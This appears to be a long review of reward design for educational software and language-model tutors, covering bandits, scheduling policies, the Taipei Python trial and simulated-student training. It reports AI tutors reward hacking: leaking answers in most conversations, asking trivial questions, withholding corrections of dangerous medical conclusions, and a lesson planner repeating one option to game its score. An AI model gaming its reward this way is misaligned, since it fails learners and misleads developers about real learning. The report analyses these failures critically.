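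Online games are convenient for optimising engagement because thousands of people play them and anyone can leave at any time. Many game designers believe that players stay longest when a game is moderately difficult. The 2013 experiments with Battleship Numberline tested this by changing the size of the targets, among other things. Larger targets are easier to hit because they allow less accurate estimates.

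In the first experiment, with 10,478 sessions, players with the largest targets hit them 63% of the time, compared with 29% for players with the smallest. The players with the largest targets also made 34% more estimates and stayed 18% longer. Lomas and colleagues thought the game might still have been too hard, so they ran a second experiment with 69,642 sessions and targets covering up to 40% of the number line. Players again stayed longer the easier the game was, and the researchers never found a point where it became too easy, although they had expected such large targets to be boring.

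Among 1,392 players who had made more than 30 estimates with decimals, those with large targets improved more slowly over the first 30 than those with small ones. The evidence is limited, because most players had left long before their thirtieth estimate, and the game recorded improvement only within a single session. Large and small targets may also teach somewhat different things. Even so, the design that was best at keeping players was probably not the best at teaching them.

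A *multi-armed bandit* algorithm could have made this choice automatically. It tries several designs and gradually sends more players to whichever has produced the highest reward so far, while still testing the others occasionally. If the reward had been playing time, a bandit running Battleship Numberline would have sent more and more players to the easy versions with large targets.

*Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem* (Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2016) compared bandits with random assignment in two experiments on the design of an educational number game. The bandits explored the possible designs quickly and gave fewer players the low-scoring ones. The researchers nevertheless concluded that people have to stay involved to make sure the algorithm is optimising the right metric, and the earlier results show why. A bandit can efficiently find which target size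 holds players longest, but if it receives only playing time, it has no information about whether they are getting better at decimals.

Other projects have chosen similar rewards. *Trading off rewards and errors in multi-armed bandits* uses data from Treefrog Treasure, a fractions game in which 34,197 players started with one of 64 versions of the first two number lines. The versions differed in features such as tick marks and how quickly hints appeared, and the reward was how many number lines a player went on to solve. The paper notes that a standard bandit would have produced better outcomes for players than its own method, but would have given designers less information about the weaker versions. Better outcomes here means more number lines solved, which may or may not reflect a better understanding of fractions.

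In 2014, Travis Mandel and colleagues trained a policy to choose which concept each player should meet next. They used records from Refraction, another fractions game, and tested the policy with about 2,000 new players. It scored 32% higher than other ways of ordering the material on a reward based on the levels players completed. This was technically impressive because the researchers had trained and checked the policy on old data before any new player saw it. But they didn't measure learning outside the game, so the extra levels could reflect better teaching, an easier route through the game, or both.

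### When engagement and learning part

How much a student learns from a tutor depends on how much they practise and how much they learn from each piece of practice. A change that makes students stay longer can therefore be worthwhile even if it makes the practice slightly less effective. In the first Battleship Numberline experiment, players with the largest targets made 34% more estimates. If they had learned 10% less from each one, they would still have learned about 21% more overall. If they had learned 25% less, the gain would have disappeared, since 1.34 × 0.75 is about 1. The slower learning curves show that these players did learn less from each estimate, but not whether the loss was large enough to cancel out the extra play.

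Some changes avoid this trade-off. In the second experiment, players who got 45 different fractions stayed longer than players who got only six, even when the two sets were about equally difficult. Variety probably also helps with learning, because it gives players more fractions to practise. Bigger targets keep players in the game by making it easier, so they're much more likely to reduce what players learn.

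Extra time on a tutor also replaces time spent on something else. The Tennessee students attended remedial sessions just as often as the control group, so every minute on Khan Academy replaced a minute of other mathematics practice. Almost any extra use is likely to help a student who would otherwise do nothing. But if a student already practises regularly, the extra minutes might replace a lesson with a good teacher, and the student could learn less mathematics despite being more engaged with the software.

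The way schools pay for software can make this conflict worse or better. Holt notes that districts could pay vendors only for the time students spend on a program. This would stop schools from paying for unused accounts, but it would also give vendors a reason to make lessons longer or easier. Education Next quotes Raymond Pierce, president of the Southern Education Foundation, who would rather pay only for growth in achievement. Vendors would then still need students to use the program, but they would not be paid for time in which students learned nothing.

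## Rewards for choosing the next activity

A vendor paid only for growth in achievement would still have to decide whether each student should next translate a word, study a worked example or solve a problem. Researchers who have programmed computers to make this choice have used rewards ranging from the number of words remembered a week later to the time saved on each problem.

### Words still known a week later

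Atkinson (1972), in *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary*, had 120 Stanford undergraduates study 84 German nouns for about two hours. On each of 336 trials, a student saw 12 German words, tried to translate one, and then saw the correct translation. The computer picked the word at random for one group, and students in a second group picked their own. For the other two groups, the computer calculated which word to practise in order to raise scores on a test a week later.

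The calculation used Atkinson's three-state model of memory, in which a student knows a word permanently, knows it temporarily or doesn't know it. Practising a word can make it temporary or permanent, and a mistake on a different word can turn a temporary word back into an unknown one. Atkinson assumed that students would forget all their temporary words within a week, so the reward counted only permanent ones. On each trial, the computer chose the word on the list with the best chance of becoming permanent:

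chance = P(temporary) · x + P(unknown) · y

Here x is the probability that one practice makes a temporary word permanent, and y is the same probability for an unknown word. Suppose x is 0.3 and y is 0.2, and the computer has to choose between two words with these made-up probabilities:

| Word | Permanent | Temporary | Unknown | Right answer now | Becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haus | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 95% | 8.5% |
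| Löffel | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 40% | 21% |

A reward for right answers during the lesson would favour *Haus*, which the student almost certainly knows, whereas Atkinson's reward favours *Löffel*. A reward based on a test straight after the lesson would be better than counting right answers during it, but it would still give full credit for words the student knew only temporarily.

The results a week later were:

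| How the next word was chosen | Words translated correctly | Gain over random order |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 38% | – |
| By the computer, treating all words as equally hard | 54% | 42% |
| By the student | 58% | 53% |
| By the computer, allowing for each word's difficulty | 79% | 108% |

The ranking had been the reverse during the lesson because the more successful methods kept returning to words the students didn't know.

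The 108% gain is partly due to a weak comparison, since Atkinson didn't expect random order to work well. The students who chose for themselves are a tougher comparison, because Atkinson had told them to practise words they didn't know. The best policy still beat them by 21 percentage points.

Both computer policies had the same reward and the same three states. They differed only in their parameters, which came from an earlier group of students. One policy used the same five parameters for every word and did slightly worse than the students' own choices. The other used five for each word, or 420 in all, and did much better than the students' choices. A reward for lasting knowledge therefore also needs a good model of how students learn, because the computer has to predict during the lesson which words they will remember later.

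Other vocabulary experiments support this. Two used a model that left out forgetting and found no significant benefit from calculating the order. Some later policies with more detailed models of memory did better than Atkinson's. But vocabulary is an unusually easy case, because learning the German for "spoon" has little effect on whether a student can learn the German for "house".

### Saving time

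In *ADVISOR*, Beck, Woolf and Beal (2000) wanted software to learn from data how to teach, partly to make tutors cheaper to build. They designed its policy to minimise the time students spent on each problem, and it succeeded.

Students who need less time per problem may be learning faster, but a policy can also save time by choosing quick activities that teach little. Suppose one problem takes 30 seconds and has a 2% chance of teaching a skill, while another takes two minutes and has a 12% chance. A policy rewarded for reducing time per problem would choose the first, even though the second teaches more per minute (6% against 4%). In 1962, Smallwood suggested dividing the learning gain by the time taken, which would have favoured the longer problem. Mandel and colleagues' reward for completing levels in Refraction has the same weakness as ADVISOR's.

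A recent simulation tried to show how rewarding speed can distort teaching. In Hallmark (2026), in *PedagoReLearn*, a program chooses between teaching, quizzing and reviewing until a simulated student reaches the top level on every concept. It receives these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step | −1 |
| Correct quiz answer | +1 |
| Wrong quiz answer | −0.2 |
| Full mastery | +500 |

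After training, the program needed about 25 steps to reach mastery, compared with 37 for a fixed cycle of teaching, quizzing and reviewing. The program also chose quizzes more often than any other activity. Hallmark attributes this to the immediate point for a correct answer and argues that the policy conflicts with what psychologists know about making learning last.

This evidence is weak. The simulated students never forget, so the simulation cannot show whether faster mastery reduces retention. The program chose quizzes only 36 to 39% of the time, compared with 33% under an even split, and self-testing generally helps students remember. The program still chose reviewing about 30% of the time, although reviewing had no special benefit for students who never forget. All the runs used the same rewards, so we can't tell whether removing the quiz point would have changed anything.

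Some of the numbers are also odd. Choosing activities at random took exactly as many steps as the fixed cycle, with no variation between runs. A program that reaches mastery in 25 steps should earn more than 470 points under these rewards, but the reported averages are about 123 and 126. Hallmark describes the paper as work in progress, and it is best read as illustrating a problem that experiments with real students would have to confirm.

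### Where calculated policies have worked

By the end of 2018, researchers had run about 40 controlled experiments in which people learned from a policy that the researchers had derived from data. In just over half, the policy did significantly better than every *baseline*, meaning the other ways of choosing activities that the researchers tested. Many of these effects were larger than 0.8 SD. But success depended heavily on what the policy was choosing:

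| What the policy chose | Results |
|---|---|
| Separate facts, such as vocabulary | Better than every baseline in 11 of 14 studies |
| Examples that illustrate a single concept | Better than at least some baselines in most studies |
| The type of activity, such as a worked example or a problem | Better in 4 of 10 studies, and better only for weaker students in another 4 |
| Topics that build on one another | No study in which the policy beat every baseline |

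The last row is closest to what a mathematics tutor does. If a student struggles to add fractions, the tutor has to decide whether to give more practice or go back to equivalent fractions, and the right choice may depend on everything the student has done so far. Researchers have good theories of how people forget separate facts, but no comparable general theory of how to order connected topics. They have instead tried to learn the order from students' records, but this may take far more data than a typical study collects.

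Policies also did worse in ordinary classrooms. Only 3 of 15 classroom studies found a policy clearly better than the baselines, and another 4 found a benefit only for weaker students. In laboratory studies, people often learned something completely new from the software alone. School students usually knew some of the material already and had other lessons on it, which made it harder to estimate what they knew and to measure what the policy added.

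Researchers also tested many of the successful policies only against weak alternatives. In 71% of the studies with a positive result, including those where only weaker students benefited, they compared the policy only with random order or with other calculated policies that had no record of working well. The same was true of 35% of the other studies. Some researchers included a policy designed to teach badly. Comparison with such a policy can show that the order of activities matters, but not that a calculated order is better than a sensible teacher's.

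Random order isn't always a bad choice, since it tends to space out the practice of each word. But a tutor choosing between worked examples and problems can follow a simple rule instead, starting with examples and gradually leaving more steps for the student. This suits the usual finding that beginners learn more from worked examples and experienced students from solving problems. Several policies that beat a random mixture of examples and problems were never compared with this rule.

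### Policies that work only in the model

A policy can fail even if its reward is right. Researchers usually fit a model of student learning to old records, calculate the best policy for that model, and then test the policy on students simulated with the same model. If the model is wrong, the policy may depend on the model's errors, and the simulation will not reveal this because it contains the same errors.

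For example, if a student model doesn't include forgetting, the best policy for it might teach every topic once and move on. The simulated students would do well on a final test at the end of the year, but real students might not.

Researchers who built a fractions tutor for fourth- and fifth-graders fitted a model to records from more than 1,000 students and used it to design new policies for choosing activities. The model predicted clear gains, but students taught with these policies did no better on the final test than students who got the activities in a conventional order. At least two other projects that relied on a single model had similarly disappointing results.

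In 2017 the fractions team responded with the *robust evaluation matrix*, a table that tests each policy on several different models of student learning. Here is an invented example, with predicted scores out of 16:

| Policy | Model without forgetting | Model with forgetting | Model with fast and slow learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| One topic at a time | 10.5 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
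| Mixed topics | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

A designer who had only the model without forgetting would teach one topic at a time. The results in the full table support mixing the topics, which improves on the usual order whichever model is most accurate.

The team then used the matrix to choose a policy for a new experiment. In their first experiment, students in the conventional group had completed about 48 problems each, compared with 28 or fewer in the other groups, so the time each problem took seemed to matter. The new policy started with the problems that earlier students had finished fastest and skipped any whose skills a student had probably mastered. Every model the team reported predicted a gain over the conventional order, from 0.31 to 2.23 points on a 16-point test, and most predicted at least one point.

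The experiment included 220 students. Those with the new policy averaged 7.97 on the final test, compared with 8.12 for those with the conventional order. They had improved slightly more since the pre-test, by 1.55 points compared with 1.32, but the difference was not significant.

The researchers found two likely reasons. The new students came from a different population than the earlier ones, and the models had misjudged how long problems would take. Earlier students had often done the "quick" problems late in the course, after a lot of practice. The new policy put these problems first, and students took much longer on them. A robust evaluation matrix, which tests a policy on several models, can expose an error in one model, but it did not expose this one because all the models took their times from the same old records.

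Another method, *importance sampling*, uses no model of learning. Researchers take old records in which the tutor chose activities partly at random, and give more weight to students whose activities match what the new policy would have chosen. The weighted results give an unbiased estimate of how well the policy would work. However, matches quickly become rare as the number of steps grows. With two equally likely options at each of ten steps, only one student in 1,024 would have followed a given sequence by chance, and the fractions tutor had 155 activities.

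### Using real test gains as the reward

A policy can also learn directly from students' results. Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, did this in a short online course on linear algebra with 12 activities and a six-question test before and after. Apart from a constant, the reward for each learner was

(questions wrong before and right after) − 0.2 × (activities assigned)

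The 0.2 is a penalty for using the learner's time, so an activity is worth assigning only if it leads at least one learner in five to get one more question right. The software updated its policy as learners finished the course, so it didn't need old records or a list of the skills in each activity.

In a randomised experiment with more than 1,000 learners, some followed a calculated order of activities, some followed a fixed order, and some chose their own activities. Among those who finished, the calculated-order group learned more than the fixed-order group and about as much as the group that chose its own, with fewer activities than either. The calculated-order group also had fewer dropouts than the group that chose its own. This is a better test than many earlier ones because letting learners choose is a realistic alternative.

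The reward excludes questions that a learner got right before the course and wrong after it. Bassen and colleagues left these out because the first answer could be a lucky guess or the second a careless slip, but this means that the policy isn't penalised for confusing a learner. The reward also gives credit for lucky guesses on the final test and doesn't measure retention after a delay.

Tutoring software has more difficulty learning from test results as a course gets longer. With at most 12 activities before the test, it has some chance of working out which ones helped. After 150 activities, it can infer very little about any one of them from a single test score. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in training tutors, in which frequent rewards are easier to learn from but easier to exploit, while delayed results reflect student learning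 more closely but are noisier.

### A five-month trial in Taipei

The largest recent trial, reported in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), taught Python to students at ten high schools in Taipei. Everyone had the same video lessons and chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and was instructed not to give answers away. The researchers randomly assigned students either to a fixed order of practice problems, from easy to very hard, or to software that chose the difficulty of each problem. The software used a frequent reward, and the trial tested its effect with an exam given much later.

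Students took the final exam on paper, without digital devices, and outside graders marked it. Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

Chung and colleagues equate 0.15 SD with six to nine months of schooling, based on estimates that students normally gain 0.2 to 0.3 SD in a year. That conversion is shaky, because teaching can raise scores on a test written for a particular course more than scores on the broad tests behind such estimates. The Hechinger Report quotes Chung calling it "not a perfect estimate". But 0.15 SD is a useful gain from changing only the choice of practice problems.

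The main analysis also excluded 154 final-year students, whose course had started early and who had the adaptive software for only about half of it. The researchers had not registered this exclusion in advance. With these students included, the effect falls to about 0.12 SD and is no longer statistically significant. There was a good reason to exclude them, but the result is less secure than the headline figure suggests.

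The software did not learn from exam scores. Its reward was for matching each problem's difficulty to the student's estimated skill, based on the theory that students learn most from work slightly beyond what they can do alone. With levels numbered from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard), the reward for each choice was

1 − 0.25 × |level chosen − level judged right for the student|

The software judged the right level by estimating how many serious attempts a student would need to solve a problem. Whether answers were right or wrong was little use, because students kept submitting code until it worked. A language model therefore read each student's submissions and counted only those that changed the program's logic, ignoring corrected typos. The right level rose as the estimated number of attempts fell past thresholds the researchers had set by hand.

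In simulation, the researchers found that a neural network trained on the same reward learned to choose a very hard problem every time. Under their formulas, harder problems always teach the simulated student more, so a student who gets only very hard problems soon becomes good enough for "very hard" to be the right level. Over 15 problems, the usual homework for a module, always choosing the hardest level earns about 85% of the maximum reward with the slowest learners in the model and 95% with the fastest, before any extra penalties. The network was exploiting the reward and the student model together, so the researchers had to add larger penalties for starting with hard problems.

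Students in the trial did not get this network. Their software updated its estimate of each student after every problem, planned several problems ahead, and had to include some medium and hard problems in each module. In simulations, its choices still averaged 2.7 on the scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.8 for a fixed order. In the trial, students with the adaptive order also got harder problems on average, though the researchers describe the difference as modest.

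So the gain may have come partly from harder practice and not only from matching problems to students. Chung and colleagues argue against this using a pilot study, in which harder problems seemed to help students with Python experience but not beginners. In the main trial, the beginners were the ones who gained. But the pilot analysis covers only 28 students, too few to rule out a general benefit from harder problems.

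Students with the adaptive order completed about as many problems as the others but spent more time on them and made more attempts. Statistically, this extra effort accounts for nearly all of the gain in exam scores, but it may not be the cause, because nobody assigned students to work longer. ADVISOR's reward for minimising time per problem would have penalised the extra time. Giving a third group equally hard problems in a fixed order would show whether the software needed to adapt to each student.

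## Rewards for training language-model tutors

The software in Taipei chose among four levels of difficulty, but a language-model tutor writes its own replies and can always give the student the answer. Designers can instruct the model not to do that, as they did with GPT Tutor, or train it with a reward. Training takes thousands of conversations, far more than most developers could hold with real students and follow up with tests. Developers have therefore built most of these rewards from other language models, which play the student, predict what a student would say or grade the teaching.

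### Why helpful models give answers away

To make a model helpful, developers usually have people or other models compare pairs of replies, then train it to produce the preferred kind more often. Someone who asks for the value of x will usually prefer the reply that contains it. They also choose right after reading the replies, so this training tends to reward solving the current problem, regardless of how the student does on a later test.

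Researchers call it *answer leakage* when a tutor gives the student the solution it was meant to help them find. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, measured it in ordinary models acting as mathematics tutors. GPT-4o leaked the answer in 35% of conversations, DeepSeek V3 in 47%, and the largest version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, in 61%.

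Newer models still give away answers. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* found that GPT-5 often wrote out the whole solution when replying to a student's mistake. When annotators preferred another tutor's reply, their usual complaints about GPT-5 were that it had revealed the final answer and left the student too little to work out.

Instructions help, but some models follow them much better than others. Chang and colleagues told several general-purpose models to teach by asking questions and had a separate model grade how well each avoided giving away answers. Gemini-3-Flash scored 80 out of 100, GPT-5.1 scored 52, and a large Qwen3 model scored 32.

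### Rewarding a simulated student's success

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model to tutor a simulated student, the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They used 10,000 mathematics problems that the student model could solve between 1% and 60% of the time on its own. The tutor and student exchanged up to 16 messages in each conversation. The student model then read the whole conversation and answered the problem several times, and the share of correct answers was the main part of the reward.

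The rest of the reward came from language models acting as judges, which read the conversation and accepted or rejected the teaching. The full reward was

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) · λ

where r_sol is the share of right answers, and r_ped is 1 if every judge accepts the conversation and 0 if any judge rejects it. The penalty λ is therefore what the tutor loses for a rejected conversation.

In the invented example from the start of the report, showing the answer earned 0.35 points more than asking a guiding question when the reward counted only solving the current problem. For the guiding question to be the better choice, λ has to be above 0.35 if the judges catch every leak, and above 0.70 if they catch only half.

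After training, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on 500 new problems and used a judge from a different model family to count leaks. The gain in the table is the student model's solve rate after the conversation minus its solve rate before.

| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that leaked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
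| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Rewarding only the student's success raised the rate of leakage from 29.3% to 89.5%, a clear case of reward hacking. Even when instructed not to, tutors trained with a low penalty stated solutions outright or asked questions such as "2+3=?" that left the student only the last step of arithmetic.

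A larger penalty generally reduced both leakage and the student's success. However, the tutor with λ = 1.25 did better than the one with λ = 1.0 on both measures, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance in training.

### A student that does not learn

A leaked answer counts as a success under this reward because the simulated student always has the transcript as input when it answers the same problem the tutor has just discussed. If the transcript contains the answer, the student model only has to copy it.

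The student model doesn't change during the conversation either, because its parameters, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Without the transcript, it would have solved the problem on the final test exactly as often as before the conversation, however good the tutor was. The whole 36.2-point gain is therefore assisted performance, as is the 21.2-point gain of the tutor that rarely leaked. Ranking tutors by this gain would repeat the mistake of ranking the Turkish students by their practice scores.

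A gain without leakage shows that the tutor's hints were useful, at least to another language model. But a hint that helps Llama 3.1 correct a mistake may not help a twelve-year-old who doesn't understand fractions. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper measure of learning would need a delayed test on new problems, and that they had not tried their tutors with real students.

The reward also did little to make the tutor accurate. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors*, a version of this tutor was factually correct in only 39.8% of its replies, and in 33.4% when the student had made a mistake. GPT-5 graded the replies strictly, passing only 13.7% of those from an untrained Qwen3 model of similar size. The tutor also lacked the correct solution, which some other tutors received. Even so, a student who can already reach the answer may do so despite a false explanation,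 so rewarding success only weakly encourages accuracy.

### An early diagnosis and a dangerous silence

The same shortcut appeared in medical teaching, along with another that could be more harmful. *ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a tutor to lead a group of simulated medical students through a patient's case. The tutor was supposed to ask questions that helped the students find the diagnosis themselves.

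In early experiments, a reward that emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis produced a tutor that announced the diagnosis too soon. The students reached the correct answer without having to examine the evidence or discuss what they were unsure about.

A reward that emphasised friendliness produced a tutor that agreed too much. When a student drew a dangerous medical conclusion, it sometimes softened the correction or left it out. Students who aren't corrected may go on believing that a harmful treatment is safe, whereas a leaked diagnosis at least gives them a correct fact. This tutor could still have scored perfectly on a measure of answer leakage, because it withheld information the students needed.

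He and colleagues observed both shortcuts during development but don't report how often either occurred. They responded with a reward that graded the structure of the tutor's output, its analysis of the students, and its medical accuracy and safety. They also added a *veto*, which replaced the whole reward with −15 if the tutor failed on safety, factual accuracy or basic structure, so a pleasant tone could no longer make up for dangerous advice.

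The veto applied to 8% to 12% of the tutor's attempts at first and fewer than 2% by the end of training. When the researchers trained a version without it, the average safety score on one set of cases fell from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10. The score for teaching strategy hardly changed (8.33 against 8.30), so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the drop in safety.

A language model gave those scores. Two hundred medical students also tried the tutors and rated this one 8.61 out of 10 on average, slightly above OpenAI's o3 at 8.42. The students did not take a test of what they had learned, and the Harvard physics students showed that such impressions can be a poor guide to learning.

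### Predicting the next reply

A better simulated student could in principle fix some of these problems. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) used a model that predicts whether a student's next reply will be correct. The model does a form of knowledge tracing for conversations, estimating how well the student knows each skill the tutor's question requires. When one question was answered correctly and another incorrectly, the model gives the first a higher probability of a correct reply 76% of the time.

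The researchers collected several possible tutor replies at each point in a set of mathematics conversations, and scored each one by

score = λy + (1 − λ)r

where y is the predicted chance of a correct answer and r is GPT-4o's rating of the teaching, on a scale from 0 to 1. They set λ to 0.5 and trained a Llama 3.1 model to favour the higher-scoring replies. Its replies had an average predicted chance of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o's and 0.45 for those of human tutors. GPT-4o rated the trained tutor's teaching about as highly as its own.

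The result is less impressive than it looks because the same predictor supplied half of the reward and was then used to evaluate the trained tutor. The researchers had checked its accuracy on existing conversations, but it could be less accurate on replies that training had selected for their high predictions. In those conversations, crowd workers had played the tutors and GPT-3.5 had played the students, so the predictor had learned to predict GPT-3.5's responses.

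Even with a perfect predictor, the easiest way for a tutor to get a correct next reply is to ask an easy question. Suppose a tutor can ask for 2 + 3, with a 95% chance of a right answer and a teaching rating of 0.6, or ask the student to explain a mistake, with a 50% chance and a rating of 0.9. With equal weights, the easy question scores 0.775 and the request for an explanation scores 0.70. Scarlatos and colleagues included the teaching rating partly to discourage such oversimplified questions. They found no sign in GPT-4o's ratings that the tutor relied on them, but GPT-4o also produced the ratings used in training.

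### Do simulated students behave like real ones?

Most developers still create a simulated student by telling a language model to act like one. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this approach against real conversations between middle-school students and human tutors on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. They stopped each conversation just before the student replied, had a model write the reply, and compared it with the student's actual reply. Their simplest instructions were a lightly edited version of those Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had used.

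The table shows how often the simulated reply matched the real one. Two replies count as the "same kind of reply" if, for example, both answer a mathematical question. The last column covers only replies in which the real student made a mistake.

| Simulated student | Same kind of reply | Both right or both wrong | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with simple instructions | 50% | 59% | 2% |
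| GPT-4.1 with a personality profile | 53% | 60% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on real conversations | 67% | 57% | 7% |
| The same Llama model, trained further on the researchers' measures | 68% | 58% | 5% |

When simulating students, GPT-4.1 almost never made the mistake the real student had made, so a tutor trained with it would encounter few of the misunderstandings real students have. Training on real conversations helped, but the resulting model still matched only about one mistake in fifteen. These figures probably understate how good the simulators are, because a real student asked the same question again might make a different mistake. Without knowing how often students make the same mistake again, we can't say what a perfect simulator would score.

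The last row shows a problem also seen in tutors. The extra training rewarded the average of seven measures of realism. Most rose slightly, but the match on mistakes, arguably the most important measure for a tutor, fell from 7% to 5%. The researchers warn that training on such automatic measures can lead to reward hacking.

Chang and colleagues built a simulated student that comes closer to learning, with a record of which pieces of knowledge the student has mastered that is updated after each exchange. To test its realism, they showed human experts replies to 1,000 real tutoring situations from Eedi and asked whether a student or a simulator had written each one. The experts were right 61.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the replies were fairly convincing. They did only slightly better with two older simulators, at 63.3% and 65.3%. But this tests whether the simulator writes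 like a student, not whether a hint that raises the simulator's mastery would also teach a real child.

### A simulator fitted to individual learners

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulators on the records of real chess players, English learners and mathematics students. Most learners leave too few records to train a model on those alone, so *StudentSim* first trained one model on the records of many people in the same subject, then adapted a copy to each of 60 individuals.

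They tested *fidelity*, which is how well a simulator reproduces what the person it imitates did on new problems. In chess, the simulators predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 imitating the same player and 45% for Maia2, a specialised model of human chess. The advantage over GPT-5.4 was much smaller in mathematics, where the simulators scored 64% and GPT-5.4 scored 61%.

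They also tested *responsiveness*, which is how often a simulator corrects a mistake after reading a tutor's guidance. The StudentSim simulators corrected their mistakes 91% of the time in chess and 92% in mathematics, against about 72% and 71% for GPT-5.4. These percentages are weaker evidence of realism, because a simulator scores by reaching the correct answer, whether or not the real person would have. A simulator that accepted every correction would score 100%, although no real class behaves that way. In chess and mathematics, the real players and students never saw the guidance, because a language model wrote it afterwards.

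The researchers then used the general chess simulator, before its adaptation to individuals, to train a tutor. The tutor commented on a player's bad move, the simulator chose a new move, and a chess engine measured the improvement. Eight competitive players rated the resulting comments without knowing which tutor had written them:

| How the tutor was trained | Comments without a misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
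|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the simulated player | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

With GPT-5.4 as the simulated player, the reward produced a tutor that made misleading errors slightly more often than one with no reward training. GPT-5.4 might have found a good move despite a bad explanation, in which case the tutor would still have been rewarded.

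StudentSim clearly produced the best-rated tutor, but the comparison doesn't show that a more realistic student was the reason. Unlike the GPT-5.4 reward, the StudentSim reward included a penalty for comments that misdescribed the board and a bonus for the intended teaching style. These two checks are close to what the players rated under accuracy and personalisation, where the gains were largest. The gain in quality of guidance, which neither check targeted so directly, was only 0.23 points over the GPT-5.4 version. Giving both rewards the same checks would make the comparison fairer.

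The players judged the comments, but nobody measured whether reading them improved anyone's chess. The simulator also responds to one piece of guidance at a time, so it can't simulate a player forgetting a lesson or applying it in a later game. Yang and colleagues name this as the next problem to work on.

### A score for good teaching

A developer can write down what good teaching looks like and reward the tutor for doing it, instead of simulating the student. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (October 2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, tested what happens when a tutor pursues a score of this kind.

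The researchers gave a tutor a short description of a learner and asked it to plan five activities. For each activity, the tutor chose the difficulty of the content, the type of task, the amount of support, how the learner would take part and the approach to the subject, each from four options. The researchers scored each of the plan's 25 choices from −1 to +1 by how well it suited the learner's knowledge, stage of learning and circumstances, using tables based on theories of learning. The plan's score was the average of these scores.

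Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro planned lessons for 2,000 invented learners, and its plans scored 0.29 on average. The researchers tried to improve its 30 lowest-scoring plans. They worked out the highest-scoring choices for 589 learners, including the 30 these plans were for, and trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to make those choices.

Thirty-one educators rated the plans from 1 to 5 before and after the training, in two rounds several weeks apart. All had a degree in education and were taking a graduate programme on AI and education. They didn't know about the score or which plans had changed. The researchers also included eight of Gemini's highest-scoring plans, unaltered, as controls.

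| Plans | Teaching score before | Teaching score after | Educators' rating before | Educators' rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 retrained | 0.05 | 0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 controls | 0.59 | 0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The score rose by 0.37 while the educators' rating fell by 1.43 points. Their ratings of the controls hardly changed, so the educators had not simply become harsher.

In every new plan, including those for 200 learners who did not appear in training, the trained model used the same options for all five activities. If the first activity was iterative practice, for example, so were the other four. The model also gave all 200 learners the same type of task, so it had stopped adapting that choice to the learner. The score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the average, which was meant to measure how well a tutor adapts to the learner, still rose because the other four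 scores improved.

### Why repetition gets the highest score

This follows from how the score works. Call the learner's situation s and the score for choosing option a in that situation f(a, s). Let a* be the option with the highest score. For any n choices from the same list of options,

[f(a₁, s) + f(a₂, s) + … + f(aₙ, s)] / n ≤ f(a*, s)

because no term on the left can be larger than f(a*, s). Choosing a* every time makes the two sides equal, so no other plan can score higher. If a* has no ties, any plan that includes a different option scores lower.

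The proof holds no matter how well the researchers judge the individual options. Suppose that for a beginner a worked example scores 0.8, guided practice 0.5 and an independent problem 0.1. Five worked examples average 0.8, while two worked examples, two rounds of practice and an independent problem average 0.54. Most teachers would prefer the mixed plan because they expect the learner to have gained experience by the end. The score is calculated as if the learner stayed equally inexperienced throughout, so reducing the support lowers it.

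The proof applies only if the score evaluates each choice separately and the situation stays the same. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz suggest that many current teaching scores have this form, including the reward from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. That goes too far, because the judges used for that reward read the whole conversation and could reject it for being repetitive. In a conversation, the situation also changes whenever the student says something new. The proof applies most directly to lesson plans and to checklists that grade each step against a fixed description of the student.

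### What the experiment can support

The researchers calculated the highest-scoring choices and taught them to the model directly, so the training examples were already completely repetitive. The experiment therefore shows that a model can easily learn the highest-scoring plan and that educators dislike it, but not that a training process would discover the repetition by trial and error.

They may also have disliked it partly because the wording of the plans had changed as well as the choices. In training, each choice came with a stock description from a bank of 100 phrases, and the model copied one of these word for word in 748 of the 750 descriptions in the new plans. The new descriptions were shorter than the originals and included almost nothing about the particular learner.

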